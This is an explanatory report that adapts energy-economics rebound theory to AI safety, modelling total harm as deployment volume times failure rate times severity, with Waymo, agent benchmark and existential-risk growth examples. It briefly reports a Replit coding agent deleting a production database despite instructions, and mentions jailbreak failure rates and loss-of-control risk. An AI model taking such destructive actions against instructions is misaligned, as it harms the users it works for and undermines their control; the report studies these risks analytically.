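# When growth in AI deployment outpaces gains in safety per action

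## Total harm as volume, failure rate and severity

The harm AI systems do in a year depends on how much people use them and how safe each use is. When engineers make a system less likely to fail, they lower the expected harm from each action. But if the same improvement leads people to run the system far more often, total harm can fall by less than the engineers hoped, stay the same, or rise. Energy economists call this kind of response rebound.

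Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, became safer per mile, but its cars drove so many more miles that crashes still rose. It reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and another 186 by 5 October 2026, while its crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) gives these figures, taking the crash counts from a dashboard that the researcher Matthew Raifman and colleagues built from government records. The counts and rates cover different years, so one should not be divided by the other, but the overall direction is clear enough.

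Just over 80% of the crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% involved a suspected serious injury. The number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of harm, and an estimate of total harm must include severity as well as mileage and crash rate.

### The three factors

Write V for deployment volume, the number of actions that AI systems take in a given period. Write p for the failure rate, the probability that a single action goes wrong, and s for severity, the average harm per failure. Total harm H, the harm to expect over the period, is then

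H = V × p × s

Total harm equals V × p × s almost by definition. V is the number of actions, p is failures per action and s is harm per failure, so multiplying them cancels actions and failures and leaves harm. The inverse of the failure rate, 1/p, is reliability, the average number of actions per failure.

If an agent performs a million actions a month and fails once in a thousand, and each failure does $50 of harm on average, it fails 1,000 times a month and does $50,000 of harm. If its developer makes it ten times as reliable, the same volume leads to 100 failures and $5,000 of harm. But if users respond by giving it 20 million actions a month, it fails 2,000 times and does $100,000 of harm.

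Estimating total harm still requires defining an action, a failure and a harm. For a chatbot, an action might be one reply, a failure a reply that gives dangerous advice, and the harm any injury or loss that results when a user acts on that advice. Failures often cause no harm. These have a severity of zero, so s already includes the chance that a failure causes any harm.

For a coding agent, the natural unit of action is a single command. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The deletion was the failure, and the resulting harm would be the lost data and the hours of repair.

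For a driverless car, a mile can serve as the action and a crash as the failure, though "crash" needs a definition. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, from an independent study of roughly 50 million miles. That is well below the "fewer than six" in the Los Angeles coverage. Different periods may explain part of the gap, but a different threshold for what counts as a crash probably explains more. Counting every scrape raises the failure rate, p, and lowers the severity, s. Total harm is the same under either count, except that the stricter one leaves out the harm from scrapes.

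### The choice of unit

The same freedom applies to the action itself. Suppose that 500 programmers at one company use coding agents for a month, and that the agents fail 100 times at an average cost of $300. Here is that month in four units:

| Unit of action | V | p (failures per unit) | V × p | s | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (a fragment of text) | 400,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |
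| Step (one command) | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |
| Task | 20,000 | 0.005 | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |
| User | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |

For the same $30,000 in harm, a vendor could truthfully advertise one failure in 10,000 steps, and a critic could truthfully reply that there was one failure for every five users.

Small units have a technical advantage because a large unit, such as a user-month, can contain several failures, which makes p an average count instead of a probability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) favors a hazard per step for agents, added up over the run. With a constant hazard h, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At h = 0.0001, this is 0.499% for 50 steps and 0.995% for 100. According to the paper, doubling the length of a run more than doubles the probability of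 failure, but that requires a hazard that rises during the run. With a constant hazard, the probability slightly less than doubles.

Comparing failure rates from two dates can be misleading if the relation between units, such as the number of steps per task, has changed. If a new agent fails half as often per step but takes four times as many steps per task, its failure rate per task has doubled. Agents are moving toward more steps per task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

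The choice of unit also matters for robotaxis. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the empty share grows, crashes per ride rise even if crashes per mile stay the same. Any unit works for computing H, as long as V and p use the same one and it doesn't change between periods.

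### Where the formula comes from

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) is the standard source for splitting risk into likelihood and consequence, and draws many of its examples from nuclear power. In it, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers form a list of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. Adding up the probabilities from the most damaging scenario downwards produces a risk curve, which shows the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage.

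Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the products gives the expected damage, which is the mean of that curve. H is a number of this kind, so it can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates the two. For example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a certain yearly loss of $1,000 have the same expected value, but few people would treat them alike.

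Their refined definition of risk includes volume implicitly. It replaces probability with frequency, measured in occurrences per trial or, for a turbine that trips at a power plant, in occurrences per year. A frequency per year is trials per year times failures per trial, so it combines V × p in one number. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, multiplies a probability per year by a loss in euros to get a risk in euros per year. Merging the two factors matters little for a turbine, which runs for about the same number of hours whatever its trip rate. But people can run a piece of software twenty times as often next year, and the merged number doesn't separately show volume, the factor most likely to change for software.

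### Three versions for AI

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as one minus the probability that it violates a constraint during a task (p) times the expected severity if it does (s). Another language model checks each task for breaches such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and the worst breach sets the task's severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. One minus the score is p × s, the harm per task, which does not account for volume. Among 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the recent frontier models had markedly lower violation rates in a simulated customer-service test.

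For choosing between two agents to do the same job, this is the right quantity. It cannot tell anyone whether harm is growing. An agent that scores 0.99 and handles 10,000 tasks produces 100 units of weighted harm. Its successor scores 0.998, five times better, and handles 100,000 tasks; it produces 200. The omission matters more because Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that organisations require minimum scores before they promote an agent from a pilot to production. Promotion of that kind multiplies V. (They are alert to the other weakness of the product. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, but keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere cannot mask a rare catastrophe.)

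Safety benchmarks normally leave out volume. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail proportions, which measure only the failure rate, p. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity.

Yu and colleagues propose to restore volume to the calculation by converting a benchmark failure rate into a yearly legal liability. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo's handling of requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A medium-sized platform receives about 3.6 million queries a year, of which roughly 1%, or 36,000, are jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around the model's restrictions. The model fails on 0.6% of those, or 216 times. About 0.2% of failures lead to a legal claim, with average damages of $31,591, so the average failure costs about $63. The yearly total is around $13,600, which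 Yu and colleagues round to the nearest power of ten. Every input is a rough guess, and the 1% covers jailbreaks of all kinds, so the result is good only as an order of magnitude. For a platform with a million daily users, they estimate a liability two to three orders of magnitude higher at the same 0.6% failure rate.

In their second illustration, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the "good" threshold 12.5% of the time. After weighting for reach (59% for OpenAI's model, 3% for Anthropic's) and for how far the replies fell short, they estimated a burden of potential harm about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model. Since its reach was about 20 times as large, this implies that it did somewhat less potential harm per conversation but far more in total. The burden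 is an index based on assumed usage, not a count of injured teenagers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to people who misuse AI. For each route of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds (which corresponds to the failure rate), times the harm per success. The paper then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. The formula shows whether AI adds harm through more attempts, a higher chance of success or more harm per success. The central estimates for cyberattacks include the first two effects and hold harm per success fixed. A further multiplier represents how a company releases its model. Public access through an interface counts as 1, vetted access as less, and freely downloadable models can count as more. Under the paper's central assumptions, which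 it describes as its own illustrative priors, exposure would have to drop to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

Subtracting the harm that AI displaces also matters for Waymo, because H in its plain form counts only the harm AI systems do. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. When robotaxi miles replace human-driven ones, Waymo's own crashes can rise while total road crashes fall, but extra miles displace no human crashes.

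Volume appears in two of the three formulas, but the analyst sets it separately, so lowering the failure rate in either formula leaves volume unchanged. In practice, people may change how much they use AI when it fails less often.

### Elasticity

Economists measure such responses with elasticities. Suppose that a city cuts its bus fare by 10% and ridership rises by 5%. The percentage change in ridership is half the percentage change in the fare, so the elasticity is 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign). Fare income is the fare times the number of rides, so it falls to 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 of what it was. In a second city, the same cut raises ridership by 20%, an elasticity of 2. Income there rises to 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08 times what it was, even though each ride costs less.

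The failure rate corresponds to the fare, and actions correspond to rides. The deployment elasticity, ε, is the percentage rise in deployment volume that a 1% rise in reliability causes. If ε stays at 0.5, a tenfold gain in reliability multiplies volume by 10^0.5, about 3.2, and failures drop to about a third. If ε is 1.3, volume grows twentyfold and failures double, as they did for the agent with 20 million actions a month. If severity stays constant, total harm falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

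ε counts only the growth that safety work causes. Suppose the agent's twentyfold growth came entirely from cheaper computing and would have happened without the safety work. Then ε is zero, and the old failure rate would have produced 20,000 failures instead of 2,000. The safety work prevented nine-tenths of the harm, even though recorded failures doubled that month. Waymo's crash counts are ambiguous in the same way, because a robotaxi fleet also grows with investment and with permission to enter new areas.

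Severity can also respond to reliability. Its elasticity, σ, is the percentage rise in severity that a 1% rise in reliability causes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also as more capable and used more autonomously than any before it. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic explained this with a comparison, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice. An elasticity can't be calculated from this case, because the risk rating is a judgement and capability rose along with alignment. Still, Anthropic reported better conduct and higher risk for the same model, which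 leaves open whether AI that is safer per action is also safer in total. That depends on how much volume (V) and severity (s) change when the failure rate (p) falls.

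## When a reliability gain raises total harm

### The backfire condition

Total harm rises after a reliability gain if volume and severity together grow by a larger percentage than reliability does. To see why, write reliability as R = 1/p, so that H = V × s / R, and let reliability rise by 1%. By the definitions of the two elasticities, volume then rises by ε% and severity by σ%, while dividing by the larger R takes off 1%. Small percentages add, so total harm changes by

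(ε + σ − 1)%

Logarithms give the same result without the approximation. Since ln H = ln V + ln s − ln R, the slope of ln H against ln R is exactly ε + σ − 1. A safety gain therefore lowers harm if ε + σ is below 1 and raises it if ε + σ is above 1. With fixed severity, σ is zero, so the threshold is ε = 1.

The derivation for AI is this report's own, but *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) gives a formula with the same mathematical form for energy.

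When ε = 1 and severity is fixed, volume grows exactly as fast as reliability, so the number of failures stays the same. For example, suppose a company tolerates ten incidents a month and responds to each reliability gain by giving its agents more work until incidents return to ten. Its elasticity is 1, however large the gains are.

Greater severity can raise total harm even when the growth in volume is too small to do so alone. Suppose that ε is 0.8 and σ is 0.3, and that an agent becomes ten times as reliable. Volume grows 6.3-fold, so failures fall by 37%. But the average failure does twice as much harm, so total harm rises by 26%. A company that counted only incidents would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

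One reason severity can rise is that people supervise a reliable system less. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) defines an elasticity for part of this process, the percentage rise in expected loss when the level of automation rises by 1%. It holds the failure rate and the loss per harmful event fixed, so expected loss changes only through the chance that a failure causes harm. That chance is part of s in H = V × p × s. To use invented numbers, if a 1% gain in reliability leads a company to automate 0.2% more, and the automation elasticity is 1.5, then σ is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The paper gives no estimates of the elasticity, but predicts higher values where failures are irreversible, as in robotic surgery, than where people can correct them afterwards.

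Average severity can also rise when no single use becomes more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues add up expected harm over separate routes of attack, and the same method works for ordinary uses. Suppose an office agent drafts emails and pays invoices, with the same failure rate at both jobs. Drafting accounts for 90% of its actions but only 20% of the harm. Its owners respond to a 1% gain in reliability with 0.4% more drafting and 1.2% more payments. Total volume grows by 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48%, so harm would fall by about half a percent if average severity stayed the same. But weighting the increases by each job's share of harm gives 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.04%, which exceeds the 1% reliability gain, so total harm rises by 0.04%. The 0.56 difference between the two averages is a severity elasticity, and it comes entirely from the shift toward payments.

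### Failure rates and success rates

Developers often publish success rates. If we measure the response of usage against these instead of failure rates, the threshold above which a reliability gain raises total harm is no longer 1.

If an agent fails 1% of the time, raising its success rate by 1% takes it from 99% to 99.99%, which removes 99 of every 100 failures and makes the agent a hundred times as reliable. When the failure rate p falls by a small amount d, the success rate, 1 − p, rises by the fraction d/(1 − p), while reliability rises by the fraction d/p, which is (1 − p)/p times as large. Total harm rises only if volume grows more than reliability, so the elasticity of volume with respect to the success rate must exceed (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 9 at a 10% failure rate, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

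An analyst who ignores this can be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose a customer survey finds that usage rises by 0.2% when the success rate rises by 0.01%, an elasticity of 20. If the product succeeds 99% of the time, ε is 20/99, or about 0.2, and safety work still removes most of the harm it was expected to remove. If the product succeeds 90% of the time, the same elasticity makes ε 20/9, or about 2.2, and safety work increases total harm.

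If reliability is measured as 1/p, the threshold is 1 at every failure rate. This measure also has no upper limit. A success rate of 99.5% cannot rise by even 1%, but the corresponding failure rate of 0.5% can still halve many times, doubling 1/p each time.

### Elasticity and rebound over large improvements

Elasticities describe small changes, but AI systems often improve by large multiples. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and its users raise volume from 1 million actions a month to 1.5 million. Failures fall from 10,000 to 7,500 a month. They would have fallen to 5,000 if volume had stayed the same, so the extra use has cancelled half of the expected reduction, which is a rebound of 50%.

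The elasticity is ln 1.5 / ln 2 = 0.58. It is higher than the rebound because rebound compares the total increase in volume, 50%, with the total increase in reliability, 100%, while elasticity compares the increases at each small step. Reliability doubles in about 70 steps of 1%, and a 0.58% rise in volume at each step compounds to 50%. Reliability compounds faster than volume, so the ratio of their cumulative increases falls from 0.58 at the start to 0.50 at the end.

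In general, if reliability rises by a factor m and severity is fixed,

Rebound = (m^ε − 1) / (m − 1)

If severity responds too, ε + σ replaces ε. The formula gives these values, with the elasticity from the example written as 0.585:

| Gain in reliability | Rebound at ε = 0.585 | Rebound at ε = 1 | Rebound at ε = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 100% | 130% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 100% | 146% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 100% | 211% |
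| 100-fold | 14% | 100% | 401% |

An elasticity above 1 always means a rebound above 100%, so either measure shows whether an improvement backfires. But their values can otherwise differ widely. A rebound of 58% measured after a 1% improvement would poorly predict the rebound after a hundredfold improvement, even if the elasticity stayed the same.

A low rebound can also be falsely reassuring. After the hundredfold gain, the engineers expect failures to fall from 10,000 to 100. A rebound of 14% sounds minor, but it leaves nearly 1,500 failures, about 15 times as many as they expected. For large gains, it is safer to estimate ε and calculate the failures from it, though ε itself may change as reliability improves.

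### Growth that reliability did not cause

Volume also grows for reasons unrelated to safety. Economists separate the causes of a country's growth with growth accounting, which assigns a share of it to labor, capital and technology. The same method works for harm. If independent growth multiplies volume by 1 + n in a year, and reliability rises by a factor m, then total harm changes by the factor

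(1 + n) × m^(ε + σ − 1)

Suppose the failure rate halves every year, ε is 0.3 and severity is fixed. Each year's safety gain, including the extra use it causes, multiplies total harm by 2^(−0.7), or about 0.62. Growth in use from other causes cancels this reduction at a rate of 2^0.7 − 1, or about 62% a year. Above that rate, total harm rises every year, though it would rise faster without the safety gains. The break-even rate is 100% if ε is zero and about 7% if ε is 0.9.

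Falling prices alone could produce growth of this size. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows that cheaper AI leads firms to spend more on it in total only when the price elasticity of demand is below −1. At exactly −1, spending stays constant, but each halving of the price still doubles the number of tokens firms buy. If prices halved every year, token volume would double every year without any contribution from safety.

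This is why growth in volume and harm cannot prove backfire. Here are two histories of an agent that starts with a million actions a month and a 1% failure rate, which then falls to 0.5% over a year:

| | With independent growth | Without independent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent growth | 100% | 0% |
| Deployment elasticity (ε) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Monthly actions after a year | 2.46 million | 2.46 million |
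| Monthly failures after a year | 12,300 | 12,300 |
| Monthly failures if p had stayed at 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Effect of the safety gain | 38% fewer failures | 23% more failures |

Everything an outsider could record is the same in both columns. In each, dividing the growth in volume by the growth in reliability (both in logarithms) gives 1.3, which would lead an outsider to conclude that the safety work backfired. If volume grew independently of the safety work, that conclusion is wrong, because there would have been 7,700 more failures a month without it.

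Causation can also run the other way, with planned growth in deployment leading to gains in reliability. A company that plans to expand its use of agents tenfold has good reason to make them more reliable first. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell raise this problem for energy, where people choose efficiency and consumption together. They argue that several studies may therefore overestimate rebound, and they recommend modeling the two decisions jointly.

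The records can still rule out backfire in some cases. If independent growth is zero or positive, the apparent elasticity is an upper limit on the true elasticity, so an apparent value below 1 rules out backfire at fixed severity. Falling total harm also rules it out, provided that volume and severity were not shrinking for other reasons. Rising harm is compatible with either column. Telling them apart requires an estimate of the failures that would have occurred without the safety gain, for example by giving the safer version to a random half of customers and comparing how much each half uses it.

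### *Existential Risk and Growth*

Economists have asked the same question about whole economies, where the harm in question is human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Growth gives a society more dangerous technology, but also more resources to spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, represent this with a hazard rate, δ, the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time:

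δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here δ̄ is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most society could consume. The policy choice x, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that maximum society does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, by spending on protection or by banning risky production methods. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and a lower x reduces it.

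Since consumption is C = A × x, the formula can also be written as

δ = δ̄ × A^(α − β) × C^β

At a fixed level of consumption, better technology lowers the hazard only if β exceeds α. A society could then become safer by keeping its old standard of living and putting all the new capacity into safety. If β is less than or equal to α, even doing this does not lower the hazard, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. In the original draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner similarly warns that catastrophe is unavoidable if risk grows too strongly with scale and the returns to research diminish too quickly.

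The condition β > α makes greater safety possible but does not guarantee it, because a richer society will usually consume more. The second formula can be used to find how much consumption can grow before the hazard rises, though this derivation is the report's own. If a 1% rise in technology leads to a c% rise in consumption, the hazard changes by (α − β + βc)%, so it rises when c exceeds 1 − α/β. This has the same form as the backfire condition, but with consumption in place of deployment volume and a threshold below 1.

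Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate their model with α = 1 and β = 2, which puts the threshold at one half. At first their planner, who weighs consumption against survival, gives up nothing for safety. Consumption grows as fast as technology, so c is 1, and at 2% growth the hazard also rises by 2% a year. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. In the long run c approaches 0.4, and the hazard falls by about 0.4% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the hazard's rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

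The fall depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by a parameter γ, which is 1.5 in the illustration. If γ is 1 or less, c settles at the threshold, and the hazard either levels off or falls too slowly for long-term survival. The values of α and β are also illustrative, chosen along with δ̄ partly to make the curve easy to see and partly to match a present hazard of about 0.1% a year.

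In this model, the hazard and the chance of survival can rise together, because survival depends on the hazard added up over all future years. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, the hazard would immediately rise by 22%. But the chance of long-term survival would also rise, by about 0.7 percentage points from about 65%, because civilization would skip ten years of exposure on the way to a safer period. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high, if some risky technology already exists.

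That conclusion concerns technology as a whole. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional and study its speed, whereas an AI developer also chooses between making systems more capable and making them safer. An example in their own paper shows how much this matters. Safety tools improve on a fixed schedule that cuts the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while other technology independently raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, civilization may survive. If faster development pushes k above 1, catastrophe becomes certain, even though the safety tools still improve on the same schedule.

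Some danger may not depend on the volume of AI use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the hazard of operating a model, which accumulates each month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance in capability. Slower development adds months of operating hazard and leaves the training hazard unchanged, but it also gives safety research more time. In Gan's model, the knowledge gained from that research protects every later system. Without this protection, the final model would be too dangerous by a factor of about 57 in a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed limits on the pace of AI development. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety.

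Developers may also speed up or slow down in response to safety progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms whose risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced one has moved past a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. If it rises faster, restraint becomes easier to sustain, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up doesn't have to wait as long. If the same distance past the threshold becomes less dangerous, racing becomes easier to sustain, so only this second kind of safety progress could backfire through the firms' response.

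## What energy economics knows about rebound

The models above show how safety progress could backfire, but they don't measure how strongly people respond to it. Energy economists have measured a similar response for more than forty years, and the debate about it is much older.

### From Jevons to the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas". Sorrell (2011), in *Chasing our tails?*, explains how this could happen. Better engines made steam power cheaper, so mines and steelworks used more of it. This made coal and steel cheaper, and cheaper steel lowered the cost of the railways that carried the coal.

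The economist Daniel Khazzoom returned to the question in 1980, in a paper on mandatory efficiency standards for household appliances. He pointed to estimates in which a 1% fall in the price of energy for heating or cooking raised demand for it by more than 1%. If people treat an efficiency gain like a price cut, such standards would increase energy use. The economist Len Brookes argued that, across a whole economy, technology that saves energy usually raises the productivity of labor and capital as well, and by a larger proportion. Output would then grow so much that total energy use rises, even though each unit of output needs less energy.

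In 1992 Harry Saunders coined the term "Khazzoom-Brookes postulate" for the claim that, at constant real energy prices, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would have been without them. Amory Lovins had already called the idea of any sizable rebound a fallacy in 1988, "without basis in either theory or experience".

### Three definitions, with counterparts for agents

Part of the quarrel was about what to measure. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell begin with useful work, the service that energy provides, such as kilometers driven. Efficiency is useful work per unit of energy, so energy use equals useful work divided by efficiency. The reasoning behind the backfire condition then gives the basic definition:

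efficiency elasticity of energy demand = efficiency elasticity of useful work − 1

If people drive no further in a more efficient car, the elasticity of useful work is zero and they save all the fuel engineers expected. If the elasticity is above 1, they burn more fuel than before.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell wrote about boilers and cars, and applying their work to AI agents is an extension of it. Actions replace kilometers, failures replace fuel, and reliability, measured as actions per failure, replaces kilometers per liter. The elasticity of failures with respect to reliability is then ε − 1.

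Their next definition divides useful work into the number of devices, the capacity of each and how much people use it. A more efficient refrigerator won't run for more hours a year, but people may buy a larger one, or a second one for the garage. The three elasticities add up:

efficiency elasticity of energy demand = (number + capacity + utilization) − 1

For AI, the corresponding quantities are the number of agents, the authority behind each action and the number of actions per agent. Deployment volume is the number of agents times the number of actions per agent, so their elasticities add up to ε. Authority, such as the largest payment an agent may approve, affects severity. If harm per failure grows in proportion to authority, the elasticity of authority is σ, and the sum becomes ε + σ − 1, as in the backfire condition.

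Measuring only part of the growth in use can understate rebound. Suppose that a 1% gain in reliability leads a company to run 0.3% more agents, give each one 0.2% more to do and raise their payment limits by 0.4%. Harm falls by only 0.1%, a rebound of 90%. An analyst who counted only agents would put it at 30%, and one who counted only actions would put it at 50%. Most studies of cars have the same weakness because they measure the distance people drive, which leaves out any shift to heavier vehicles or fewer passengers per car.

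The remaining definition replaces the efficiency elasticity with a price elasticity. The fuel cost of a kilometer is the price of fuel divided by efficiency, so it falls by the same amount whether fuel gets cheaper or engines get better. If drivers respond to both in the same way, then

efficiency elasticity of energy demand = −(elasticity of useful work with respect to its energy cost) − 1

For example, if a 1% rise in the fuel cost per kilometer reduces driving by 0.1%, the elasticity is −0.1. A 1% gain in efficiency then lowers fuel use by 0.9%, a rebound of 10%. Economists rely on this definition because fuel prices vary far more than efficiency does, so drivers' response to them is easier to detect.

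An agent's failure cost per action is the failure rate times what the deployer loses per failure. If a vendor agrees to refund half of its customers' losses, their failure cost per action halves, just as it would if the agent became twice as reliable. An economist could therefore estimate ε from the way customers respond to such a guarantee. (The price elasticity of demand for AI models is a less direct substitute, since it measures the response to a different part of the cost.)

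The substitution works only if other costs and the quality of the service stay the same, energy prices do not depend on efficiency, and efficiency does not depend on prices or on planned use. These assumptions often fail, usually in a way that exaggerates rebound. When fuel prices rise, people drive less and also buy more efficient cars, so fuel use responds more strongly than driving does. Estimates based on fuel use imply a long-run rebound for cars of up to 64%, while estimates based on distance imply about 30%, according to Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre. People who expect to drive a lot also tend to choose efficient cars. In a study of US drivers, Small and Van Dender found that a standard statistical method that ignores this overestimated rebound by 88% in the short run and 53% in the long run, although other factors may have contributed.

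### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Direct rebound comes from greater use of the service that became more efficient, as when the owner of an efficient car drives further or a steelworks with a better furnace makes more steel. Indirect rebound comes from everything else that changes as a result. The driver may spend the money saved on fuel on a flight, and making the efficient equipment also takes energy. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of direct and indirect rebound across an economy, including the effects of lower prices and faster growth.

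The same three kinds of rebound can occur with AI. Suppose an insurer's claims agent becomes more reliable, so the insurer gives it more claims. The harm from the additional claims is direct rebound. Having fewer errors to correct also saves the insurer money, which it spends on another agent that writes to customers. The harm done by that second agent is indirect rebound, as is any harm from the safety work itself, such as a test of the claims agent that damages a live database. Cheaper claims handling may also lower premiums, attract customers and push rival insurers to buy their own agents. The economy-wide rebound is the total harm from all these effects, but the claims agent's own incident log would include only the direct part.

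### How large the measured effects are

Direct rebound is the easiest kind to measure, and most of the evidence comes from households in rich countries. Sorrell's review put the estimates together, and Sorrell later summarized them as follows:

| Household service | Studies | Best guess | Lowest and highest estimates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 17 | 10–30% | 3% and 87% | High |
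| Heating | 9 | 10–30% | 1% and 60% | Medium |
| Air conditioning | 2 | 1–26% | 1% and 26% | Low |
| Other services | 3 | Below 20% | 0% and 39% | Low |

The 87% for cars is probably too high, because it measures the response to all running costs, including maintenance and tires. Small and Van Dender, whose study is one of the most careful, used data from every US state from 1961 to 2001 and estimated a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run, when people have had time to change cars.

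In home heating, other problems are easily mistaken for rebound. In the field studies that Sorrell's review covers, homes generally fell short of the expected energy savings by 10% to 50%. Indoor temperatures rose by about 0.4 to 0.8°C on average, but only about half of this came from people's behavior. The rest came from physical effects, such as an insulated house cooling more slowly at night. Poor workmanship also reduced the savings. In one group of insulated homes, thermal cameras showed no insulation behind 20% of the cavity wall area. Similarly, when an agent's failures fall by less than expected from its test scores, its users may have given it more work, or the tests may have been too easy.

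Rebound tends to be larger where people have been using less energy than they want. A Canadian study estimated it at 29% for high-income households and 47% for low-income ones. In an Indian village, a government program gave away solar lamps that were brighter than the villagers' kerosene lamps. Daily lighting rose from two hours to four, a direct rebound of about 50%. The villagers also used the kerosene they saved for cooking or sold it, so the program saved no energy, though it greatly improved their lives. Rebound may likewise be larger at a company with a long backlog of work that it has never trusted to an agent.

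Companies are also likely to be the main users of agents, and there is much less evidence on rebound among companies than among households. Saunders estimated direct rebound for 30 US industries between 1960 and 2000, and Sorrell gives the weighted average as 62%. That is at least twice the best guess for household driving or heating.

Many economy-wide estimates are higher still. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies. Of these, 21 used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices, wages and output across the economy adjust to one another. Their average estimate of rebound was 58%. The other 12 used various methods and averaged 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency improvements.

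The estimates behind those averages vary enormously. In one model, a 5% efficiency gain across all UK industries led to a rebound of about 30%. In another, the same gain across Scottish industries led to a rebound of more than 130%, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, where buyers purchase more when the price falls. Among the 12 studies with other methods, one produced national estimates from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, a spread that Brockway and colleagues call implausible. They give particular weight to a model of the world economy that implied about 50%, and single out a statistical study of the United States that found about 100% after four years.

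The simulations also depend heavily on how easily businesses can substitute energy for other inputs, which economists don't know well. Sorrell mentions a model in which raising this one parameter from 0.1 to 0.7 increased rebound from 7% to 60%. So the energy literature gives much stronger support for the broad claim that economy-wide rebound is often large than for any particular percentage.

### Whether efficiency gains backfire

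Sorrell's 2007 review found that nobody had verified the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate. The theoretical arguments relied on stylized models, the historical evidence was indirect, and efficiency gains did not appear to routinely raise energy use across the economy. Backfire remains a real possibility because several of the later estimates that Brockway and colleagues collected are near or above 100%, but those estimates are also among the most sensitive to method.

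Between 1800 and 2000, lighting in Britain became about 1,000 times as efficient, and each person came to use about 6,500 times as much light, according to figures from Fouquet and Pearson that Sorrell cites. Energy use for lighting therefore rose more than sixfold per person. But income per person also rose fifteenfold and fuel became much cheaper, so these totals can't show how much of the growth came from efficiency. The same problem arises with an AI agent whose use grows for several reasons at once. Tsao and colleagues studied lighting around the world over three centuries and estimated that people used 1.01% more light for every 1% fall in its cost, which is almost exactly the level at which extra use cancels the whole saving.

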